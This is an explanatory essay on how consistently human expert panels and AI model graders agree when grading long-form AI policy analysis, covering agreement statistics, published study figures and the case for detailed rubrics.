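# How consistently human expert panels grade long-form AI policy analysis

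## What it means for graders to agree

AI policy analysis is an AI model's long-form analysis of a policy question, such as a memo on a bill or advice to a regulator on which of several rules to adopt. Nobody can mark such a text against a list of right answers, so developers and researchers usually ask experts to grade it. A panel is a group of experts who grade the same texts independently, and their grades are used to measure the quality of the model's work. Whether the grades are a good measure depends first on how closely the graders agree. Researchers can calculate agreement in several ways, which can give very different results for the same set of grades.

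Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make developers of the largest AI models pass an outside audit before each release. An AI model writes a ten-page memo for a committee chair on whether the bill is lawful, whether it would work and whether it is likely to pass. The legal part has to cover the possibility that federal law overrides the state's, and free-speech objections to forced disclosure. The practical part has to cover whether enough competent auditors exist and what a small agency can enforce, and the political part is a forecast.

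None of this has an answer key. No court has ruled on the bill, and good constitutional lawyers differ about what a court would do. The vote will happen eventually, but the bill's defeat would not refute a memo that gave it a 70% chance of passing. Competent people also differ on what to leave out of a ten-page memo. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) defines open-text work as work for which no key can list every acceptable text. Test builders who want objective scores have to avoid such work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 413 legal research questions for AI agents, includes only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. This excludes strategy, judgment under uncertainty and drafting choices with no single correct answer, which make up most of the committee chair's memo.

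Few researchers have measured how closely graders agree on policy writing. Most of the evidence on grading without an answer key comes from law exams, legal research, medicine and other fields.

### Consistent grades and correct grades

Reliability is how little a grade changes when another grader, or the same grader on another day, scores the same work. Validity is whether the grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose three experts each give the audit memo five points out of five, and none of them checks whether the precedent behind its legal section still stands. If an appeals court overturned that precedent last spring, their grades agree perfectly but are all too high.

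Graders can agree because of anything they share, such as the same training, the same gap in their knowledge, or the same weakness for confident prose. Each raises agreement without making the grades more accurate. Conversely, graders whose scores for a memo range from two to five points may have an average close to what it deserves. Still, reliability limits how well grades can track quality. A grade that is mostly noise cannot track anything, so it makes sense to measure agreement before asking what it reflects.

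### Four ways to count agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure. Suppose two graders read 100 reports and decide only whether each is good enough to send to the committee.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 67 passes and 7 fails, or 74% of the hundred reports. Chance alone would produce almost as much agreement, because both graders pass most of the reports. If each had passed 80 at random, they would on average have agreed on 64 passes (0.8 times 0.8 of the hundred) and 4 fails, or 68%.

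Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two graders' 74 agreements had been 37 shared passes and 37 shared fails, with the 26 disagreements still split evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.48.

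Kappa can also behave oddly. If grader A had been the lenient one in all 26 split cases, chance agreement would fall to about 65% and kappa would rise to 0.27, though a steady difference in strictness is hardly a better kind of agreement. Kappa can also be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, from hospital care, reports an item on which eight raters reached 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for larger groups) of only 0.027. On items where every rater always gave the same verdict, kappa could not be estimated because the verdicts did not vary. Panels that grade strong AI memos pass or fail will run into this problem, because most of the memos may deserve a pass. In that situation, neither percent agreement nor kappa is much use without the pass rate.

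Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 reports it also comes to about 0.19. It is useful when there are more than two graders, when some grades are missing, or when the scale has an order. On an ordered scale, it can count grades of 2 and 5 as a larger disagreement than grades of 4 and 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two graders. Alpha falls below 0 when graders disagree more than they would by chance, as might happen if one rewards a memo for taking a firm position and another marks it down for the same thing.

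The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical grades, is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the texts. Diederich, French and Carlton measured the rest in an early study of student essays, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They found that more than half the variation in grades on the same papers came from random error or the personal preferences of individual readers.

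The ICC depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how careful the graders are. Suppose the graders' errors have a variance of 1. If the policy memos range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If the memos all come from leading models and differ little, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the graders are just as careful. A low ICC can therefore mean poor graders or similar texts. Some versions of the ICC also count it as disagreement when one grader is always a point stricter than the rest, while others ignore the difference. Ordinary correlation ignores it too. Nagl points out that a correlation of 1 is possible even when every grade is three points too high, which doesn't affect how answers are ranked but can determine whether they pass.

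The adjectives researchers use to describe all these numbers are conventions. Under the common labels, a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a medical article, reports that the methodologist McHugh considers such labels too generous where errors have serious consequences. On McHugh's own scale, anything from 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate". For alpha, *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists, treats 0.80 as the threshold for high reliability and anything under 0.67 as poor. For the ICC, the same study uses a scale on which 0.58 is "fair".

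### One grader and the average of seventeen

That 0.58 is a famous figure in the grading of law exams. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, arranged for 16 American law schools to set the same one-hour essay question in their contracts exams. Each school's professor sent in five answers, and every professor then graded the whole set of 80 on a five-point scale. There was no scoring guide. The ICC for a single professor was .58, which Klein and Hart described as high agreement. The reliability of all the professors' mean grade was .96. (Nagl counts 17 professors, one more than the number of schools.)

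Both figures describe the same people grading the same essays. The .58 is roughly what to expect when one professor's grades meet another's. The .96 is what to expect when the average of the whole group meets the average of a second group just like it. Averaging lets individual errors cancel, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If one grader has reliability r, the mean of k such graders has reliability

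k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = .58 and k = 3, this is 1.74 / 2.16, or about .81. With k = 17, it is 9.86 / 10.28, or .96, which matches the published figure. The match is only a limited check, since statisticians commonly derive the reliability of a mean and that of a single grader from the same components of variation. The calculation does show how the two figures are related and how quickly the gains from adding graders shrink. The second and third professors together add about .23, and the next fourteen together add about .15.

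The formula can also show how many graders a panel needs to reach a given reliability. Professors like these would reach .80 with three graders and .90 with seven. Other tasks can require much larger panels. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three evaluators graded AI answers to questions from patients after back surgery. For overall quality, the ICC was .524 for a single evaluator and .768 for the mean of three. The figures were .250 and .500 for accuracy, and .154 and .353 for relevance. By the formula, a reliable mean grade for relevance (.80) would take 22 evaluators. Policy panels rarely have the budget for that many, so mean grades will usually stay unreliable on criteria where single graders barely agree.

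Averaging also has limited power to improve validity, because it does not cancel errors that graders share. The formula assumes that graders err independently, and a larger panel only reproduces shared errors more consistently. The professors' average grade correlated .56 with the length of the answer and .25 with the quality of the handwriting. It correlated .63 with the average grade of two laymen, and slightly more, .68, with a combination of length and the student's law school admission test score. However, Klein and Hart also found that grades on the common question correlated .71 with the students' grades in the course, so the essays did reflect something lasting about the students. Length may also be a partly legitimate basis for grades, because an answer that covers more issues takes more words.

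A follow-up by Linn, Klein and Hart, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (1970), also had mixed results. High grades went to essays that dealt with major issues and argued both sides while pushing for a conclusion, as a law professor should want, but also to essays that used legal jargon. Poor handwriting was associated with low grades. When an AI model writes the memo, handwriting no longer matters, but length and jargon matter more because the model can produce any amount of either. Most of the models that Drozdov and colleagues tested wrote far more than the attorneys did in their reference answers, which averaged 536 words. One model averaged about 2,320.

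### A model against the majority

Panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a model grader, an AI model that grades the output of AI models. To justify this choice, they often report that the model agrees with experts better than experts agree with each other. The usual evidence for this claim compares two different things, though the claim may still be true in a given case.

If one more professor, exactly as good as the others, had joined the 1968 exercise, the newcomer's grades would correlate about .58 with those of any single colleague, leaving differences in severity aside. They would correlate about .68 with the mean of three colleagues and about .75 with the mean of all 17. (The expected correlation is the square root of the product of one grader's reliability and the mean's reliability.) The correlation rises because a mean of more graders is more reliable, while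 the newcomer's skill stays the same. If the newcomer were a model, someone could compare its .75 correlation with the panel mean to the .58 correlation between individual professors and wrongly conclude that it grades better than any professor.

The clearest real demonstration comes from another field, the grading of AI-generated images. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, had four people label 168 images on a three-point scale and compared their labels with those of a model grader. Pairs of humans had an average weighted kappa of .53. The model's kappa against each person ranged from .53 to .58, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The same model's kappa rose to .73 when it was compared with the majority verdict of those four people on the same images.

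Legal research is closer to policy work. Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three model graders mark 341 items from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. The model graders matched the attorneys' majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of items, with kappas of .71 to .73. The attorneys' figures were 83.4% and .64. The paper's text describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, but its results table labels it as agreement between attorneys. Nagl also reads it as agreement between attorneys, and objects that the comparison is not like for like.

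With three graders and a pass/fail verdict, either all three agree or exactly one of the three pairs does. If the table is right, average pairwise agreement of 83.4% therefore means that the attorneys were unanimous on about 75% of items. On the other 25%, two of the three formed the majority, so the average attorney sided with the majority on about 91.7% of all items, more often than any of the models did. This comparison favors the attorneys, because each one's own vote counts toward the majority. A fair comparison would use the model's agreement with individual attorneys, but the published figures give only a range for that. For the model grader that Drozdov and colleagues selected, average agreement with one attorney could be from 79% to 87.5%, depending on whether its misses fell on the unanimous items or the split ones. Since the attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time, the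 model may have been a slightly worse grader than an attorney or a somewhat better one.

Comparing graders' kappas can also mislead when they are calculated on different items. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), on medical handbooks, had two annotators classify 200 pairs of answers. They agreed on 146, for a kappa of .655. The model grader's kappa was .842, but it was calculated only on those 146 pairs. The 54 pairs on which the humans disagreed, presumably the hardest, therefore lowered only the humans' kappa.

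The model grader's advantage can disappear when researchers compare its agreement with individual people to the agreement between individual people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked AI responses for particular faults, with two people on each response. Kappa was .71 between the model grader and individual people, and .76 between people. The gap is small and the sample was only 90 responses, so the two levels of agreement are best treated as roughly equal.

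Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the fair comparison into a procedure. Suppose three experts, A, B and C, have graded the same memos. The procedure sets A aside and checks, for each memo, whether the model's grade or A's is closer to those of B and C. It then does the same with B set aside, and with C. The model passes if a statistical test shows that it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of the experts. The test includes a small allowance in the model's favour because human grading costs more. It needs at least three graders and between 50 and 100 texts. At least one model passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets, so model graders can do well even when the comparison is fair.

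Such a test cannot show that the grades are valid. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that standard agreement scores do not separate random noise from systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. Elangovan and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond correlation* that a single overall correlation between human and machine grades can hide important discrepancies, and they recommend separately examining items on which humans are uncertain.

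Xu and colleagues had this problem with the model grader that had looked as good as a human. In a second round, they compared images made from two kinds of instruction. The model scored images from one kind 0.38 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, while two human annotators put the difference at 0.03. The bias was larger than several of the effects the researchers were trying to measure, and their earlier check for bias had been too coarse to detect it.

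## What panels did when they graded policy writing

The most useful figures on how closely experts agree about AI-written policy texts come from two senior United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) employees, who independently graded reports on countries in conflict. Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025) describe the system that produced the reports in *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*. It collects news articles, conflict data and economic indicators about a country, then uses a language model to write a report with recommendations. They picked 15 combinations of country and period and generated four reports for each, using two models (GPT-4o and LLaMA 3) and two versions of the instructions. They sent the reports that passed automated checks to the two experts, who were among the intended readers.

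The experts answered seven yes/no questions about each report, such as whether it was relevant, complete and free of repetition. They also compared pairs of reports and chose the more complete one, the more accurate one and the one they preferred overall. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was as follows:

| | GPT-4o, instructions 1 | GPT-4o, instructions 2 | LLaMA 3, instructions 1 | LLaMA 3, instructions 2 |
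|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | .54 | .57 | .42 | .54 |
| Yes/no questions | .53 | .51 | .50 | .61 |
| Comparisons | .52 | .52 | .26 | .31 |
| – more complete | .58 | .58 | .24 | .12 |
| – more accurate | .54 | .54 | .17 | .12 |
| – preferred overall | .44 | .54 | .36 | .48 |

Most of these figures are "moderate" on the usual scale. If .54 is the reliability of one grader, a panel needs four graders to reach a reliability of .80, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. At .26, it needs twelve.

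The experts agreed much less when they compared LLaMA's reports, but the samples are too small to draw a firm conclusion from that difference. There were probably no more than 15 comparisons per question in each column, and a kappa of about .5 from 15 comparisons has a standard error of roughly .2. It is also unclear which reports the experts compared. Nemkova and colleagues write that the experts preferred GPT-4o's reports in 76% of cases and LLaMA's in 24%. In their results table, however, 76% and 24% are the shares for the two sets of GPT-4o reports, and the two LLaMA sets have 65% and 35%. This suggests that the experts compared each model's reports only with other reports from the same model.

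The kappas for all questions together may also overstate agreement. For one set of GPT-4o reports, the combined kappa (.57) is higher than the kappas for the yes/no questions (.51) and the comparisons (.52). An average of the two could not be higher than both, so Nemkova and colleagues probably pooled the answers before calculating it. Pooling can raise kappa when the questions differ in difficulty. If both experts passed every report on relevance and failed every report on repetition, their kappa for those two questions together would be 1, even though neither had told a good report from a bad one. If the yes/no kappas also come from pooled answers, they partly reflect agreement that some questions are easier to pass than others.

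The experts may also have been inconsistent with themselves. They judged whether more than 90% of a report was relevant, and also whether no more than 10% was irrelevant. These questions are nearly the same, but only the one about irrelevant material was among the questions on which the reports scored worst.

None of the ten questions was about the quality of the recommendations. To a committee chair reading a memo on AI audits, that quality matters more than whether the memo repeats itself, and graders would probably find it harder to agree on.

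### Pooled verdicts

Three experts judged policy recommendations in a study of Chinese social security. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten papers from a Chinese journal on the subject, removed the policy recommendations, and had GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the rest of each paper. The experts worked independently, without knowing the source of each set of recommendations. They ranked the three sets for each paper, with ties allowed, and commented on their strengths and weaknesses. By average rank, DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine papers and the original researchers for one, while GPT-4o came last for nine.

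A result this lopsided is not noise. If the experts had ranked at random, the chance of any one author coming first at least nine times out of ten would have been about one in a thousand. But the results table contains only the pooled order for each paper, which leaves open how widely the experts shared the preference. For example, three experts could have ranked one paper's recommendations like this:

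| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Researchers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

The three experts each gave a different ranking, and one put the winner last, but the pooled ranking is the same as if they had all agreed with expert A.

The experts may also have agreed with each other because they all liked detailed advice, whether or not the details were sensible. In an example that Ke and colleagues print side by side, on insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1's advice is much longer and more specific than the researchers'. It includes contribution rates, fines and a timetable, while the researchers mostly offer principles. Some of this difference may come from editing. The researchers had written in paragraphs and the models in bullet points, so Ke and colleagues hid who wrote what by having DeepSeek-R1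 condense the researchers' recommendations into bullet points. Other people checked that the meaning had survived, but the winning model was editing a competitor's work and may have removed some of the reasoning.

In *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025), models wrote policy briefs from scientific papers. A model grader (Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the briefs, and two people scored a small sample to check it, with ten cases for each of six tasks. The paper reports only the average of the two people's scores, so readers can't tell how closely the two agreed. For complete briefs by three models, the human averages were 80.0, 79.1 and 65.9 points out of 100, and the model grader's were 83.7, 83.5 and 68.9.

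These averages don't show how much individual scores differed, since an average of 80 could come from scores of 79 and 81 or from 60 and 100. The people scored ten briefs, while the model grader seems to have scored all 85, because its averages are identical to those Wu and colleagues report elsewhere for the full set. In another check, a policy expert sorted ten summaries into good and bad. Wu and colleagues had picked the five that the model grader scored highest and the five it scored lowest, which left out the summaries with middling scores, where graders are most likely to disagree.

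Reporting only a panel's average grade loses the same information. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, experts give AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. An average of C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F.

In an earlier experiment, *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (2024), Safaei and Longo tested briefing notes, the documents in which government analysts set out a problem and recommend what to do. Software wrote some of the notes, people wrote others, and people edited a third set that software had drafted. Two panels of retired senior public servants, unusually well qualified for the task, graded the notes with a rubric, and only one panel knew about the software. Safaei and Longo concluded that software could not produce useful briefing notes on its own but might help human analysts. The tools they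 tested were far weaker than today's.

Its design is still interesting because comparing two panels' verdicts on the same texts can show how well one panel's verdict predicts another's. But these panels differed in both their members and what they knew, so either difference could explain a gap between their verdicts.

### A lawyer who checked earlier grades

The study closest to AI regulation is *TESSA* (October 2026), in which Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT with extra instructions and reference material on the EU's AI Act. The system, also called TESSA, is meant for small companies without lawyers. The researchers put 100 questions to it and to ordinary ChatGPT, then classified each answer as fully matching, partly matching or contradicting an expected answer. They based the expected answers on official sources and a guide they had written themselves. Answers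 to single questions like these are simpler to grade than a ten-page memo.

A language model helped with the first round of classification, in which 90 of TESSA's answers and 83 of ChatGPT's fully matched. After a lawyer with more than five years' experience in AI and data protection reviewed the classifications, the numbers fell to 71 and 70. TESSA's lead shrank from seven points to one, so the two rounds gave different impressions of whether the extra material had improved the answers.

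The published totals imply that the lawyer changed at least 19 classifications for TESSA and 13 for ChatGPT, so kappa between the two rounds can be no higher than .43 for TESSA and .65 for ChatGPT. The rounds were not independent human gradings, because a model took part in the first round and the lawyer started from its results. A reviewer who sees an earlier grade may well leave it unchanged in doubtful cases, so a lawyer grading from scratch might have disagreed more often.

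Sillberg and colleagues also had the answers rated as strong, acceptable or weak on five qualities. The first author, a researcher with two years' experience in AI governance, went through a model-assisted assessment, and the lawyer then validated the legal and governance ratings. Their totals for two of the qualities and for the overall assessment were:

| Answers rated "strong" out of 100 | TESSA, researcher | TESSA, lawyer | ChatGPT, researcher | ChatGPT, lawyer |
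|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal alignment | 70 | 53 | 83 | 67 |
| Educational clarity | 99 | 99 | 99 | 92 |
| Overall assessment | 70 | 59 | 83 | 75 |

Of the two graders, the lawyer was stricter about the law and was the only one to rate any answer as weak. But both preferred ordinary ChatGPT on legal alignment and overall. Graders who differ in strictness can still agree on which system is better, which is often what a developer wants to know.

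The totals do not show whether the two agreed on individual answers. For the legal alignment of TESSA's answers, they could have agreed on as few as 23 of the 100 answers or as many as 83. Unlike most researchers in this area, Sillberg and colleagues have released a public dataset with classifications for individual answers. It includes both the preliminary classifications and the lawyer's, so others can at least calculate exactly how often those agree.

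Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, identify divergence among human evaluators as a separate problem from the gap between people and models. They draw on two cases from their own work, in which models summarized policies and sorted policy texts into categories. They argue that outputs that score well can still lack the reasoning and grasp of context that a policy task needs, and they recommend matching evaluation to people's roles and looking at the process as well as the output. Their account is preliminary and covers only two cases, so it supports the idea that evaluators diverge but not any estimate of how often.

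### High correlations with unnamed experts

The most impressive figure in this literature is a correlation of .87 between the scores of a model grader and those of experts in public policy. It comes from *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on American and Chinese policy. Most have a fixed answer, but model graders score the open-ended ones from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. As a check, PhD candidates in public policy scored a sample of the open-ended answers with the same rubric. The model's scores differed from theirs by 0.42 points on average and were within one point for 94% of the answers. The paper does not report how many candidates took part, how many answers they scored or how closely they agreed with each other.

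The correlation gives a rough idea of how reliable the candidates' scores were. If the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of that reliability, so a correlation of .87 implies a reliability of at least .76. If one candidate scored each answer, the candidates were very consistent. If each score was the mean of three candidates' scores, the reliability of a single candidate could have been as low as .51, which is lower than that of the law professors of 1968.

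One point is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 5, so the 94% is less impressive than it sounds. Bao and colleagues list the model graders' scores for ten answers from a separate test. A grader that gave every answer a 4 without reading it would have been within one point of the average score on eight of the ten.

The task was also much easier than judging a memo. The graders had a reference answer with the key points marked and gave partial credit for each point they found. Bao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the close match. Nobody can write such a reference answer for most of the committee chair's memo.

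Bao and colleagues report kappas of .83 to .88 between people, but these measure agreement about the questions, such as whether they are clear and faithful to the policy document, rather than about policy answers. Wu and colleagues report that two reviewers agreed on every accepted item in three of their tasks, but those reviewers were checking labels, not grading briefs. Both projects published agreement between people for the material with definite answers, but neither did so for the open-ended writing.

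A similar problem arises with policy research written by people. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* includes early results for 55 research papers, many of them in economics and policy. At least two paid experts evaluated each paper. Ratings by the model GPT-5.2 Pro correlated with the experts' ratings at about .4 to .6, depending on the quality being rated. For a paper on forest regeneration, the experts' overall rating was at the 50th percentile and the model's was at the 87th.

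Whether a correlation of .4 to .6 is poor depends on how well the experts agree. If a single expert's ratings had a reliability of .3, even a perfect model's expected correlation with the average of two experts would be only .68. At a reliability of .7, it would be .91. The early results do not include how much experts differed on the same paper, although The Unjournal collects each expert's ratings separately and asks for an uncertainty interval with each rating.

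Its plans for dealing with noisy ratings include using selected sets of papers on which several evaluators agree, which would make the experts look more consistent than they are. Another of its ideas, asking evaluators to predict each other's ratings, is more promising. An expert who correctly expects a colleague to disagree knows that the question is contested, while one who is surprised by the disagreement may have missed something.

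Cost helps explain why panels are so small. The Unjournal pays each evaluator $350 to $450, and evaluating a paper with two evaluators costs about $1,700, including management and other expenses. At $400 per grade, using four graders instead of two for 100 policy memos would cost an extra $80,000.

### One figure from five studies

Of the five studies from 2025 and 2026 in which experts scored or ranked policy texts, only the UNDP study appears to report how closely people agreed about the texts themselves.

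| Study | Graders | Texts | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemkova and colleagues | Two UNDP employees, independently | Up to 60 reports | Kappa of .42 to .57 |
| Ke and colleagues | Three experts, independently | 30 sets of recommendations | Pooled ranks |
| Wu and colleagues | Two evaluators | Ten cases for each of six tasks | Average of the two |
| Sillberg and colleagues | A researcher, then a lawyer | 200 answers | Separate totals |
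| Bao and colleagues | PhD candidates, number unknown | A sample of open-ended answers | Correlation with a model grader |

One pair of graders, who never had to say whether the advice was sound, is too little evidence to work out how many experts a panel on AI regulation needs. It is also too little to tell whether one model's lead of a few points is larger than the difference a new panel would make, or whether the model grader in PolicyBench agrees with experts better than another expert would. There is also no baseline for testing claims that a rubric or anonymous grading makes policy experts more consistent.

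Researchers who had two or more people score the same texts could easily fix some of this by publishing each person's scores. But old data will not be enough, because most of the texts came from models such as GPT-4o, and newer models write much better analysis. If the newer models' memos are also more alike, the ICC will be lower for that reason alone.

### Two committees for the same papers

The best evidence on whether a second panel would reach the same verdict comes from peer review in machine learning. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of the NeurIPS conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

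The committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, and in both years each rejected about half of those the other accepted. Because both committees rejected most papers, they would have disagreed on only 35% to 39% if they had accepted the same number at random, so kappa was only about a third. They agreed far more often about weak papers. When one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it more than four times out of five.

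Several reviewers and a more senior researcher made each of these decisions, and they could discuss the paper first. A panel's decision can therefore be unreliable even when several experts contribute to it. Policy panels might be more consistent, since they can give two good memos the same grade, while a conference has to choose between papers of similar quality. They might also be less consistent, because reviewers can't check a forecast about a bill the way they can check the proofs and experiments in a machine learning paper.

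Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the number of citations the papers had received. Among the accepted papers, those with higher scores had not received more citations.

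## The case for detailed rubrics

People who favor detailed rubrics think experts disagree mainly because each applies a private standard. One grader of the audit memo takes off three points because it ignores the shortage of auditors, while another hardly minds because the legal analysis is good. Both understood the memo, but they differ about what a good memo must contain and how much each part is worth, and they never discussed it. The proposed remedy is to settle those questions before grading starts and write the answers into a rubric that every grader uses.

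Nagl makes the fullest case for detailed rubrics in an October 2026 review of legal grading. In German exam law, a grade applies a stated standard to an answer, and examiners must give the candidate the main reasons for it. On this view, which Nagl adopts, a good grading method must justify its results as well as match other graders. A committee chair who sees only that a memo scored 6 out of 10 can't check the grade. If the chair can also see that the memo lost three points for ignoring a conflict with a federal program, the chair can easily look for that analysis and object if it is there.

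Nagl develops rubric-based model graders and wrote or co-wrote five of the works the review cites. Nagl acknowledges that this may bias the review.

### Grades with and without a written standard

Graders of German law exams can differ widely when they have no rubric. In Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every Correction a Different Grade", 2024), 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam, using a model solution but no list of points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. Examiners hardly use the top third of that scale, so the gap is larger than it seems. In BenGER, a collection of German case solutions, three reviewers graded 45 answers blind. The ICC for a single reviewer was .63, close to the .58 for the American professors in 1968.

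The gap between the highest and lowest grade depends partly on the number of graders, since a larger group is more likely to include an unusually harsh or lenient one. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the gap among 15 graders is about 3.5 times the standard deviation. A gap of 6.47 points then means a standard deviation of about 1.9, so only four in ten grades fall within a point of the script's average.

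Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) compared how graders marked the same texts with and without a points scheme in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*. They took 16 scripts from a mock exam in administrative law at the University of Munich, chosen to cover the whole range of grades, and paid 14 graders €8 per script. Six graders got only an outline of the solution. The other eight also got a scheme that assigned points to each part of the solution and a table for converting the total into a grade. According to Nagl's summary, the spread of grades was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it.

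If "spread" means the gap between the highest and lowest grade, as in Hufeld's study, the improvement is larger than these figures suggest, because the gap is normally wider among eight graders than among six. The standard deviation then falls from about 2.1 points to 1.0. Averaging four people's grades also halves the random error, so one corrector with the scheme was about as consistent as the average of four without it. The Unjournal pays about $400 for an evaluation, and at that rate, replacing four graders with one would save about $1,200 per text.

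With so few correctors, one or two unusually strict people in the group of six could explain part of the difference. Some of the gain may also come from the conversion table, which sets how many points a pass requires, rather than from the detailed list of points.

Grades can become less spread out without becoming more reliable. Strecker and colleagues point out that the aim is for several graders to give the same script similar grades, not for different scripts to get similar grades. Suppose the real differences between scripts have a standard deviation of 3 points. Cutting the standard deviation of the graders' error from 2.1 to 1.0 points raises the ICC from .67 to .90. But if the scheme also halved the differences between scripts by pushing their grades toward the middle, the ICC would be only .69.

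Three other legal studies report agreement among people who all used a rubric. None had people grade the same texts without one, so it is hard to know how much the rubrics contributed to that agreement.

The attorneys who worked with Drozdov and colleagues had a kappa of .64 on individual yes/no criteria. They agreed more often on whether an answer met all of its criteria, with 87.9% agreement and a kappa of .735. Agreement can be higher on this stricter test, even though one disputed criterion can change the verdict, because two attorneys who fail an answer for different reasons count as agreeing. Choosing questions with objective answers probably helped as much as the rubric did.

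Lee, On and colleagues (2025) found even higher agreement in Korea in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They used a language model to turn court judgments into lists of the issues that the court decided. Two groups of licensed lawyers then checked 44 AI answers against these lists, and Krippendorff's alpha between the groups' scores was .87. But half of the ten points depended on whether the answer predicted the court's final order, which is hard to disagree about. If half the answers got the order right, those five points alone would give the scores a variance of 6.25. If the other five points had a variance of 1.5, and the groups agreed on them only by chance, alpha would still be about .81. Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the judge had discretion over the outcome, whereas almost everything in the committee chair's memo is a matter of discretion.

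The highest agreement figure comes from the shortest texts. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had a law student and a researcher with a law PhD rate 100 AI-written statements of legal rules, each a sentence or two long. Their agreement was .96 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if the raters are bad. For example, if two people each approved 95% of the statements at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of .90. The two raters found 95 of the 100 statements valid and gave mostly top marks for quality, so their .96 is weak evidence of how well a rubric would work on more varied texts.

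Outside these studies, there is decent evidence that rubrics help people agree, but the effect depends on how the rubrics are written and used. Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review, which Nagl cites, found that rubrics raise agreement especially when they are specific to the task and come with examples or training. Nagl also cites a British study by Hanlon and colleagues (2004) in which shared criteria did not make law marking consistent when the markers did not also discuss their standards. Bar examiners therefore have graders practice on common scripts, and slip in scripts with known scores to identify graders whose standards have drifted.

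### Choices in writing a rubric

The criterion "The legal analysis is accurate and complete" could apply to any legal memo, but each grader must decide what a complete analysis contains, so graders still apply their own standards. Two graders can usually agree on whether a more specific criterion is true, such as "The memo considers whether the audits would obstruct a federal testing program," though it suits only one memo. Nagl concludes that task-specific content does more than anything else to increase model graders' agreement with people. For example, Al Zubaer and colleagues (2026) gave a model grader the sample solution and grading scheme for German exams. Its weighted kappa with human graders rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. However, the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with people.

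The drawback of task-specific rubrics is that experts have to write a new one for every question. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four attorney-hours per question, including writing the question itself and a reference answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about $154,000 on rubrics and reference answers for the 872 Chinese legal questions in *LEXRUBRIC*, or $177 per question, with three experts working on each. That is expensive for grading a single memo but cheap for a test that uses the same rubric to grade answers from twenty models.

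Criteria can be yes/no questions or have several levels. Chen and colleagues allow only yes/no questions, each with one requirement. A criterion such as "cites the right statute and applies it to audits" has two, so graders will split over a memo that does one but not the other. Nagl also prefers yes/no criteria, but wants graders to be able to answer "not applicable" or "uncertain". Otherwise a "no" could mean that the memo failed, that the point never arose or that the grader couldn't tell.

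The meaning of a total score depends on the rubric's weights. Lee and colleagues' scheme gives five points for the final order, two for finding the issues, and three for reaching the right conclusions on them. An answer that predicts the order correctly without discussing any issues gets five points, the same as one that handles every issue correctly but gets the order wrong. A law firm might find the second answer far more useful, and the lawyers' high agreement doesn't show whether five points was the right weight for the order.

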